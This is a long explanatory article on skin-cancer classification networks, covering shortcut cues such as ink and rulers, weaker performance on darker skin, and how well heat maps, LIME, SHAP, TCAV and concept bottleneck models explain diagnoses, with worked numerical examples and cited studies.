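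A test can expose the shortcut only if the cue no longer goes with the same diagnosis in the test pictures. Bissoto and colleagues arranged images into what they call trap sets, in which artefacts that went with malignant lesions in training went with benign ones in testing, and vice versa. A network trained this way had an AUC of 0.53 on the trap test, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.79 on a separate collection that they had not rearranged, so it had learned something about lesions too. The trap sets exaggerate the problem on purpose. They show that a network will rely on artefacts when this helps it in training, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them.

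The team then tried a leading method for removing such biases, which trains a network to diagnose lesions while making it worse at recognising the artefacts. On the trap test, the two treated networks had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.55. The team concluded that such methods were not ready for skin-cancer networks.

Changing the training pictures has worked better in at least one case. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes experiments with 10,250 labelled images, half of them melanomas. Once the training set included pictures with dark corners, the network learned to ignore the corners instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma. But developers can only do this for artefacts they already know about.

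In the German study, Heinlein and colleagues told the doctors to avoid known artefacts such as skin markings, so ink cannot have contributed much to ADAE's score. That is reassuring, because ADAE trained on public images that contain plenty of ink. But it also means the study cannot show how ADAE would perform on moles that doctors had already marked.

### Performance on darker skin

Most public skin-cancer images show light skin. To find out how much this matters, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, collected 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied. They call the collection Diverse Dermatology Images. They grouped the patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin) to type VI (very dark), and matched the lightest and darkest groups for diagnosis,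 age and sex. They then tested three networks:

| Network | AUC on its original test images | AUC on light skin (I–II) | AUC on dark skin (V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The networks did little better than guessing on dark skin, and DeepDerm did no better than guessing. ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%, respectively.

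All three networks also did much worse on light skin in the new pictures than on their original test images, so skin tone accounts for only part of the drop in performance. The new pictures included rare diseases and harmless lesions that had looked worrying enough to biopsy. Doctors had usually taken these pictures with a smartphone, whereas the HAM 10000 network had trained only on dermoscopy images.

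Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs had a similar gap. By majority vote, they recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Some developers use dermatologists' opinions of pictures to label training images. A network trained on such labels can learn the dermatologists' mistakes, and will make more of them on dark skin.

Retraining on the new images closed the gap between skin tones. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. These scores are still modest, and the networks might do less well elsewhere, because the retraining photographs were taken at the same clinics and in the same way as the test photographs. But the result suggests that the gap came mainly from a lack of suitable training images, not from something about dark skin that networks cannot handle.

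*Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) reviews newer collections, which are larger, though few include many cancers on dark skin. Fitzpatrick 17k has 2,168 images of the two darkest skin types, but most of its pictures show rashes and other non-tumour conditions, and Daneshjou and colleagues warn that its cancer labels are not backed by biopsies. SCIN contains more than 10,000 pictures sent in by internet users. About 6% are of the two darkest skin types, and only 1.35% show cancers or precancerous lesions. If those lesions were spread evenly across skin types, there would be about eight such pictures on dark skin. SLICE-3D has over 400,000 pictures from clinics in the United States, Europe and Australia, but lesions that nobody biopsied are labelled benign.

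Recent accuracy studies also provide little evidence about darker skin. Only six of the 1,716 patients in the German study had type V or VI skin. ADAE had a higher AUC on type IV skin (0.99) than on type I (0.87), but the type IV group had only nine melanomas.

The results for language models are inconsistent. Janizek and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, classified lesions about equally well on light and dark skin when it received only the picture. Adding example cases to the prompt made it better on dark skin and worse on light skin. A hospital could therefore change how well such a model works for different patients just by rewriting the prompt.

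Skin tone can also become a shortcut. If a training collection contains more melanomas on light skin than on dark skin, a network can use the healthy skin around a lesion as evidence. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that tests on balanced images of the same kind do not reveal this shortcut, which appears as a gap in performance between skin tones, devices or clinics. Its proposed framework changes the surrounding skin in training images but not the lesion, to make the network rely less on the background.

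### Which errors could an explanation expose?

An explanation could show whether ink affected the score in a particular case. Suppose the dermatologist had drawn a ring around the mole on the woman's calf before photographing it, and the explanation attributed the melanoma score to the ring. The dermatologist could then wipe off the ink and take another picture. In the Heidelberg experiment, heat maps did highlight the blue markings.

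The proof, however, came from scoring the same moles with and without ink. Anyone who already suspects a cue can run such a test without an explanation of the network's diagnoses. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes a version that adds rulers digitally to the clean Heidelberg pictures.

Explanations are more useful for finding cues that nobody suspected. Janizek and colleagues searched some 20,000 words for ones that matched patterns in the model's internal numbers. "Tattoo" was among the strongest matches, and when they looked at the matching pictures, they found surgical ink, which they had not set out to look for. "Neck" and "hair" matched pictures of lesions on the face, neck or scalp, and further tests confirmed that a version of OpenFlamingo gave lower cancer scores to pictures with those backgrounds. This could lead to missed cancers, and few developers would have thought to check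 for it. An audit cited by Rahman and colleagues likewise found that five dermatology classifiers used the texture of the background skin and the picture's colour balance.

Janizek and colleagues treat the words as hypotheses that need testing, and an experiment described in *ICON decomposition* (2026) supports this caution. Researchers added an artificial microscope lens or timestamp to some training pictures, so they knew which networks could have learned to use these artefacts. Two common explanation methods identified artefacts as cues even when the network had never learned them, so a developer who trusted these methods would have tried to fix a fault that did not exist.

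Some cues may be impossible to explain by any method that relies on a person recognising them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it. If a skin-cancer network used a faint trace left by one clinic's camera, a heat map might spread across the whole picture or happen to fall on the mole, and the dermatologist could not tell that the camera mattered.

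Finding the failures on dark skin required better test data. An explanation of a missed melanoma might highlight exactly the part of the lesion that a dermatologist would examine, giving her no reason to doubt the result. Daneshjou and colleagues found the failures by counting missed cancers among biopsied lesions, and reduced them with more varied training pictures, without needing to know how the networks reached any diagnosis.

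Counting can also leave a failure unexplained. At one of the German hospitals, ADAE cleared only nine of 27 lesions that were not melanomas, about half its usual rate. Heinlein and colleagues noticed that this hospital's lesions were larger and more often lacked pigment, and that its patients were older and had lighter skin. They suggest that these differences may be responsible, but the test results cannot show which of them caused the errors. If an explanation correctly identified the cue, the developers could work out what kind of training pictures to collect.

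## What do heat maps of a skin image show?

Researchers most often use a heat map to look for the cue behind a network's diagnosis. Suppose software lays one over the photograph of the mole on the woman's calf, and the lower-left corner of the mole is red. The meaning of the red depends on how the software calculated it, and the popular methods calculate different things.

### The plain gradient

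Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how strongly a network's score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, a quantity called the gradient. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the melanoma score by 0.002, the gradient for that value is 0.2. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all 150,528 numbers in the photograph. For each pixel, the map shows the largest of the three colour gradients, ignoring their signs.

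A pixel's brightness therefore shows how much a tiny change to it would move the score, not how much it contributed to the score. A blue-whitish veil might be so obvious that making it slightly paler would barely affect the score. The gradient there would be near zero and the map dark, even if the network would have classified the mole as benign without the veil. A later method, integrated gradients, is meant to correct for this by adding up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one.

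### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Their first formula gives each feature map a weight:

weight of map k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for melanoma, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the map. The formula averages the gradient over all positions, so a map gets a positive weight if stronger responses in it would generally raise the melanoma score. The second formula combines the maps:

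heat map = ReLU(Σ weight of map k × Aₖ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Take a network with only two maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], and weights of 0.5 and −0.2:

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The heat map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The software stretches this grid over the photograph, and the bottom right glows brightest.

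The strongest response, the 3 at the top right, has disappeared because it counted against melanoma. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those regions probably belong to something else in the picture, such as a cat next to the dog being mapped. In a skin image, though, the evidence for and against melanoma is often in the same mole. A dermatologist would want to know that the network had found a reassuring pattern at the top right, but she would need a second map, for nevus, to have a chance of seeing it.

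The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. They acknowledge that a reader can easily find a cat with such a map, but that it remains unclear why the network classified the animal as a tiger cat.

Grad-CAM and its forerunner, CAM, are nevertheless popular in this field. *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition* (Hauser, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 37 studies, 19 of which simply applied existing explanation methods to their own classifier. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) adds that seven of the 29 studies with dermoscopy images used CAM and five used Grad-CAM.

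### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, a method that measures how a network's score changes when parts of a picture are covered up. LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the network on every copy. Next, it fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation.

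LIME requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could use it on a product whose maker keeps the weights secret. But the simple sum may fit badly if the patches interact, and some cues do not belong to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", whose decisions no selection of patches can explain. If a skin-cancer network responded to a red tint across the whole picture, LIME would still attribute the diagnosis to particular patches.

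### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deal with interactions by borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose only two patches of the mole matter, one with a veil and one with streaks, and the network gives these invented scores:

| Visible patches | Melanoma score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Veil only | 50 |
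| Streaks only | 30 |
| Both | 60 |

If the veil appears first, it adds 40 points, and if it appears after the streaks, it adds 30, so its credit is the average, 35. The streaks add 20 points if they appear first and 10 if they appear after the veil, so their credit is 15. Together the credits account for the whole rise from 10 to 60. Covering the patches one at a time would have credited the veil with 30 points and the streaks with 10, leaving 10 points unexplained.

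With M patches, the credit for patch i is

Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other patches, |S| is the number of patches in it, and f is the score when only those patches are visible. The factorials count the orders in which the patches could appear. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of dividing the score that meets three conditions. For example, the credits must add up correctly, and a patch must not lose credit when the network changes to rely on it more. Fifty patches have more than a quadrillion combinations, so software estimates the credits from a sample. One version does this by running LIME's procedure with a particular set of weights.

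### What replaces a removed patch?

LIME and SHAP both depend on scores for pictures with parts missing, but a network needs a number for every pixel, so the missing parts have to be filled in. Ribeiro and colleagues fill them with grey. Lundberg and Lee describe a version of LIME that uses the average of the neighbouring pixels. SHAP is meant to use the network's average score given the patches that are still visible. To simplify this, software often assumes that the patches are independent and fills the gaps with values from other pictures.

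None of these replacements shows the same mole without the feature. Dermatologists count blue-grey among the colours that suggest melanoma, so a grey patch might itself raise the network's melanoma score. The average of the pixels around part of a veil is still bluish, so using it may hardly change the score, and SHAP would then attribute little of the score to the veil. A patch from another patient's picture could put pale skin in the middle of a dark mole, with an abrupt edge around it. Patches of one mole are also not independent, since a mole that is dark on one side is usually dark on the other. SHAP's mathematical guarantee concerns how to divide up the scores, and does not make these pictures realistic.

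### Maps from networks with random weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They used everyday photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes.

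Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients at each step, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values in the maps no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture.

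In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had relied on the digit's shape. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The team warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects. A person who sees the outline of the right object may assume that the network based its answer on it.

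*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of this result. It reports that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test. An ordinary photograph may make the test harder to interpret because the object that matters is also the most conspicuous thing in it.

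A dermoscopy image usually shows one dark mole in the middle of pale skin. A method that only finds conspicuous shapes would highlight the mole and appear to confirm that the network was using it. Some newer methods may do little more than find such shapes. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares maps made before and after randomisation, on a scale where 1 means no change. Eigen-CAM scored 1.000 and LayerCAM 0.920, although the randomised network could no longer classify anything. Grad-CAM++, a popular successor to Grad-CAM, scored 0.683.

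In *MelanomaNet*, Ilyosbekov (2025) used Grad-CAM++ to explain a network that classifies dermoscopy images. He reported a mean "lesion attention" of 0.60 across test images as a sign that the network mostly focused on the lesion. This is weak evidence, because much of the map may reflect the image rather than what the network learned. The score for the lesion's border is the average heat along it, and if the lesion score is likewise the average heat within the lesion, a map with equal heat everywhere could also reach 0.60. Ilyosbekov acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network follows clinical logic.

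### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A map can change when the model's weights change and still mark the wrong regions. To test more directly whether a map is faithful, researchers delete the highlighted pixels and check whether the score falls. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, describes a careful version of this test, in which between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels are replaced with values blended from their neighbours, starting with either the most or the least highlighted. If the map is faithful, the score should fall further when the most highlighted pixels are replaced first.

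A lower score after deleting the regions marked by a heat map is not enough to show that the map is accurate. In *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of colonoscopy classifiers, deleting random regions from high-scoring images lowered the score more than deleting the regions marked by any of the CAM-type maps. This does not prove that the network ignored the marked regions, because deletion creates unnatural pictures, and the damage itself may change the score. The ROAR benchmark addresses this problem by retraining the network on the damaged pictures. It found that many popular methods ranked the importance of pixels no better than chance, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations.

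### When maps of the same image disagree

In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (January 2026), Donde applied Grad-CAM, Sobol' and RISE to one melanoma network and the same 40 dermoscopy images. Sobol' and RISE both alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the network's score. One person judged by eye whether each heat map fell on the lesion.

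| Method | Fully on the lesion | Partly | Off the lesion | Off the lesion, melanomas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 19 | 17 | 9 of 20 |
| RISE | 15 | 14 | 11 | 1 of 20 |
| Sobol' | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 of 20 |

A developer would conclude from the Grad-CAM maps that the network often ignored the lesion in images of melanoma, but from the Sobol' maps that it never did. Donde also shows a melanoma that the network diagnosed correctly even though the Grad-CAM map highlighted an area almost entirely outside the lesion. The map alone cannot show whether the network relied on the background or the map is wrong.

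*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a study of parasites in blood smears, measured such disagreement by dividing the area that two maps both marked by the total area that either marked. The average for Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. On one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining fault at the edge, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP gave a little weight to many areas. Whether someone suspected the network of relying on the staining fault would have depended on which map they saw.

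Different heat-map methods may agree least when a doctor most needs help. In the examples in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, most methods highlighted a malignant lesion, but their maps varied more for a scan with no lesion, where there was nothing obvious to mark. A dermatologist who wonders why a network flagged an ordinary-looking mole may also find that the maps disagree.

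Some disagreement between heat maps is legitimate because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the image, while LIME and SHAP measure how it responds when whole patches are removed. But a dermatologist who sees one red corner is unlikely to know which of these it shows.

### Can a map expose a shortcut nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in training pictures so that they knew what each network had learned. For example, they added a hospital tag to every X-ray of children's hands from one age group. They also used stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

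Networks that relied on the tag produced maps that highlighted it when it was in the picture. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But networks that had never learned to use the tag also produced maps that partly highlighted it, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no outline to mark.

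The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps. People who saw the maps were more doubtful but did not reject the classifier, even when the team had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only people who had both the warning and a method that tested named concepts rejected it.

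*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure, by which some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. But the measure requires comparing faulty networks with sound ones, so it can help a developer who has both, but not a dermatologist who has only the network she is using.

### The interpretability gap

Even if the heat map correctly shows that the lower-left corner of the woman's mole raised the melanoma score, it doesn't show which feature of that corner did so. The dermatologist may look there through her lens, find some irregular streaks, and conclude that the network flagged the mole because of them, when it could have responded to the colour, a hair crossing the corner, or a texture that dermatologists have no name for.

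Chanda and colleagues use this kind of example to describe what they call the interpretability gap, in which the map shows where the network responded but the doctor has to guess why. She expects to find a real feature in the highlighted area, so she is likely to accept the first one she finds. This is confirmation bias again, and it is hard to correct because nothing on the map could show that she is wrong. A larger highlighted area makes it easier to find a feature that fits.

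If she finds nothing in the corner, she does not know what the network responded to. If the corner contains both streaks and the end of a ruler, she cannot tell whether the network based its diagnosis on a sign of melanoma or on the photographer's equipment. A sharper map would help her distinguish the ruler from the streaks, but it would not show whether the network responded to a streak's shape or its colour, because both occupy the same pixels.

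### What developers can do with maps

A heat map can suggest a fault in a network, which developers can then check for. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It was right only 82% of the time on a more balanced set of pictures. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was judging by gender. The team counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set and retrained the network, its accuracy rose to 90%.

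Heat maps can also highlight a ruler or ink, as they did the surgical markings in the Heidelberg experiment. In *CAMEO*, measurement rulers would have dominated the heat maps of dermoscopy images if the developers had not suppressed them. They point out that a ruler's sharp contrast affects the explanation method as well as the classifier, so a ruler that is bright on the map doesn't prove that the network relied on it. To decide how far to trust each map, they recalculated it after adding faint noise to the picture. They used the maps to separate lesions from the surrounding skin, repainted the skin and retrained the network. Errors caused by changes in the background fell to nearly a quarter, with no loss of accuracy.

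The maps were good enough for this even though they outlined the lesions poorly. Their overlap with dermatologists' outlines was only 0.42, using the same measure as the malaria study. Errors of this size matter less to developers, who work with thousands of images and can test whether the retrained network has improved.

A dermatologist with one patient's heat map can wipe off any ink it highlights and photograph the mole again. But if the map highlights a corner of the mole that contains streaks, she cannot photograph the same mole without the streaks.

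## Can a network give reasons in a dermatologist's terms?

A dermatologist would describe the corner of the mole on the woman's calf with terms such as "irregular streaks" or "blue-whitish veil". Researchers call these features concepts. They can search a trained network for patterns that correspond to each concept, or build a network that has to detect the concepts first and base its diagnosis on them.

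### Searching a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known search method, TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"). To look for streaks, a researcher collects pictures of lesions with and without streaks, runs them through the network and records the numbers that one layer produces for each picture. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the side with the streaked lesions.

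The next step is to calculate whether moving a lesion's numbers slightly in that direction would raise its melanoma score. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, and the streak direction is (0.6, 0.8). For one melanoma, the score rises at a rate of 0.5 as the first number increases and falls at a rate of 0.2 as the second increases. The directional derivative is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14

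This is positive, so a small step towards streaks would raise the melanoma score. For another melanoma with rates of 0.1 and −0.4, the result is −0.26, and the same step would lower the score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive result:

TCAV score = melanoma images with a positive derivative / all melanoma images

If 80 out of 100 melanomas have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on how large each derivative is, so 0.8 doesn't mean that streaks account for 80% of the diagnosis. Like the plain gradient, the score measures only the effect of tiny changes.

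Even two randomly chosen sets of pictures will produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different comparison pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

They also applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease. One kind of aneurysm, a sign of moderate disease, had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight the network gave that sign. TCAV can reveal such a problem but does not change the network.

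### What TCAV found in a melanoma classifier

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used TCAV on a network that sorted dermoscopy images into melanomas, nevi and seborrhoeic keratoses. They took their examples of concepts from PH², a public collection of 200 images with detailed labels, and from the 823 melanomas and nevi in Derm7pt, a public collection of 1,011 cases.

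Derm7pt takes its name from the seven-point checklist, another way of scoring a mole by hand. A doctor gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels. The doctor then adds one point each for irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular pigmentation and regression. A total of three or more usually counts as suspected melanoma.

The results with derm7pt matched the textbooks. Atypical pigment networks, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression and veils all counted towards melanoma and against nevus. Typical pigment networks and regular dots and globules had the opposite effect. With PH², several concepts were barely detectable, probably because the dataset has so few examples of them: 36 lesions with a veil, 30 with streaks and 25 with regression.

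This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Veils occur mostly in melanomas, so a direction that separates lesions with a veil from those without one will also partly separate melanomas from nevi. Moving along it could raise the melanoma score even if the network did not use the veil. Consistent with this suspicion, nearly all the melanoma signs also pushed the network towards seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Lucieri and colleagues point out that dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures do occur in these growths. But a direction that roughly separated ordinary nevi from all other lesions would have produced the same result.

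A TCAV score also describes a whole class of images. Chanda and colleagues consider such scores useful for checking a network's quality but unsuitable for a doctor diagnosing a single lesion. Some newer tools, such as Ilyosbekov's MelanomaNet, give concepts for single images. MelanomaNet uses a faster version of concept vectors alongside its heat maps.

The method of Akash and colleagues also names concepts in single images, but in skin images the concepts were mostly located on the lesion's edge, and deleting them changed the diagnosis little. Naming is not the only problem, because two methods that find patterns without naming them did even worse in the deletion test, scoring 0.37 and 0.25, compared with 0.42 for Akash and colleagues' method.

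The network may not have learned a concept in a form that these methods can find. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to read 112 features of birds, such as wing colour, from the internal numbers of an ordinary network. The readings were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for networks trained to detect those features.

### Making the diagnosis depend on named findings

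Koh and colleagues' alternative, the concept bottleneck model, has two parts. The first gives the image a score for each concept, and the second makes a diagnosis from those scores alone. Developers can convert an ordinary network by shrinking one layer to a single unit per concept and penalising wrong concept scores during training. The training images must have concept labels, but the finished model takes only an image as input.

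Suppose such a model has three concepts and diagnoses melanoma when the total is above zero. These are invented weights for the woman's mole:

| | Weight | Model's finding | Points | After correction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 2.0 | Present | 2.0 | Present | 2.0 |
| Irregular streaks | 1.5 | Present | 1.5 | Absent | 0 |
| Atypical network | 1.0 | Absent | 0 | Absent | 0 |
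| Starting value | | | −2.5 | | −2.5 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | | −0.5 |

The dermatologist looks through her lens and sees that the "streaks" are hairs. To find out what the model's diagnosis would have been without streaks, she changes that finding to "absent" and reruns the last step. The diagnosis changes from melanoma to nevus.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on the bird photographs and on knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis using ten findings, such as bone spurs. When they replaced some of the model's wrong findings with those recorded in the labels, its accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. However, a doctor using the model will sometimes change a finding that was right.

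### A melanoma classifier that lists its criteria

Chanda and colleagues, at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, built the most thoroughly documented system of this kind for melanoma. They started with 3,611 dermoscopy images of 1,981 lesions from HAM10000, all biopsy-confirmed melanomas or nevi. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew each diagnosis, explained it by choosing criteria from a list and marking where each one appeared in the image.

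The list has ten criteria for melanoma, including grey patterns, thick branched lines, black dots at the edge and blood vessels of several shapes. Three of the ten apply only to special cases: the palms and soles, the face, and moles that have grown back after surgery. The eight criteria for nevus include a single pattern in a single colour, and a symmetrical combination of patterns or colours.

A ResNet-50 network learned to detect these criteria, and a simple rule diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma criteria. Chanda and colleagues compare this to the seven-point checklist, where a doctor also needs at least two signs to reach the three-point threshold. But the Heidelberg rule counts every criterion equally, while the checklist gives some signs more weight, so two one-point signs would fall short of its threshold. The team chose a minimum of two criteria because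 it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, so the rule, like the ABCD weights, is justified mainly by how well it performs.

The screen names the criteria and outlines where the network found them. This addresses the interpretability gap, because the doctor no longer has to guess which feature of a highlighted corner mattered. To get useful outlines, the team also trained the network's Grad-CAM maps to match the areas the dermatologists had marked. These maps were on average 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with four times for a plain network. The team takes this as evidence that the system relies less on rulers and similar shortcuts, but the ratio partly measures how well the network learned to match the dermatologists' markings.

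On 200 test lesions, half of them melanomas, the version with criteria had a balanced accuracy of 81%, against 80% for a plain ResNet-50. The team repeated the comparison with eight network designs, and the version with criteria did better in six.

The team also compared the system's criteria with those chosen by clinicians who later tried it, scoring the overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). If a clinician chooses three criteria and the system two, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians.

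Agreement was fairly low, and about the same between the system and the clinicians as among the clinicians themselves. Overlap was higher when both the clinician and the system diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus (0.23).

One cause of the low figure for nevi was a criterion called "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that resembles a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common reason for diagnosing one. Many clinicians disagreed with this criterion. It is also hardly a reason, because it restates the diagnosis without describing a feature that a doctor could look for in the mole.

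### Who decides whether a concept is present?

A doctor who already knows that a lesion is a melanoma will look for signs of melanoma, and may find grey patterns that she would have overlooked in a nevus. Chanda and colleagues told their annotators the diagnosis to avoid losing images to misdiagnosis. But "grey patterns" in the training labels may therefore partly mean "this is a melanoma". A network could then learn to recognise melanomas in its own way and report the criteria that usually go with them.

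This problem is more obvious in Koh and colleagues' bird labels. If most pictures of crows had the label "black wings", Koh and colleagues gave that label to every crow. A network could therefore identify the species from its beak and report black wings without using the wings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made heat maps for such networks in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg. The researchers suspect that the heat-map methods may be partly responsible.

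Careful labels are also scarce, because only experts can supply them. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) merged four collections into one with 20,411 records and 48 concepts. Two of the collections had only written descriptions, so the team used a language model to extract the concepts from them. For example, if a caption did not mention scaling, the record could wrongly show that there was none. One collection supplied 80% of the examples of warty surfaces, and another had none. Only 465 of the records were melanomas.

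Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) try to use simpler labels in *ViConEx-Med*. Their model is trained only on whether each concept is present, but it produces a separate map of where each one appears. To test the maps, they generated more than 10,000 artificial lesions with known patches of colour, because real images rarely come with outlines of each concept. The model lists the concepts it detects, and the clinician makes the diagnosis.

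Other developers let software choose the concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports some poor results on skin images. One existing model diagnosed melanoma mainly because of the concept "cancer", and another because of "magnesium", neither of which a doctor can check against the mole.

### How information leaks past the names

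Even with good labels, a concept score can contain information beyond whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives irregular streaks a score of 0.97 in melanomas and 0.91 in nevi. A doctor would read both scores as "streaks present", but the network's last step can use the difference to tell the two diagnoses apart.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

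I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the diagnosis, c the yes-or-no findings, ĉ the graded scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. The formula measures how much better someone could predict the diagnosis from the graded scores and the findings together than from the findings alone. If the scores add nothing, leakage is zero.

Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage by training models to score one concept in a knee X-ray and then grade the knee from that score alone. They compared each model with a program that received the concept's true value. If the score carried only information about the concept, the model should not have done much better than the program. But when they trained both parts of the model together, its typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 of a grade, depending on the concept, while the program's was between 0.59 and 0.80. The score must have carried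 other information about the knee.

This came from training both parts at once, which rewards the first part for anything that helps the final grade. When the team trained the last step separately on true findings, the errors were much closer to the program's. But separate training does not always prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that graded scores carried extra information even when the concepts had nothing to do with the task, and that adding random concepts increased the amount of extra information. None of the three remedies it examined, including training the concepts first, stopped leakage completely.

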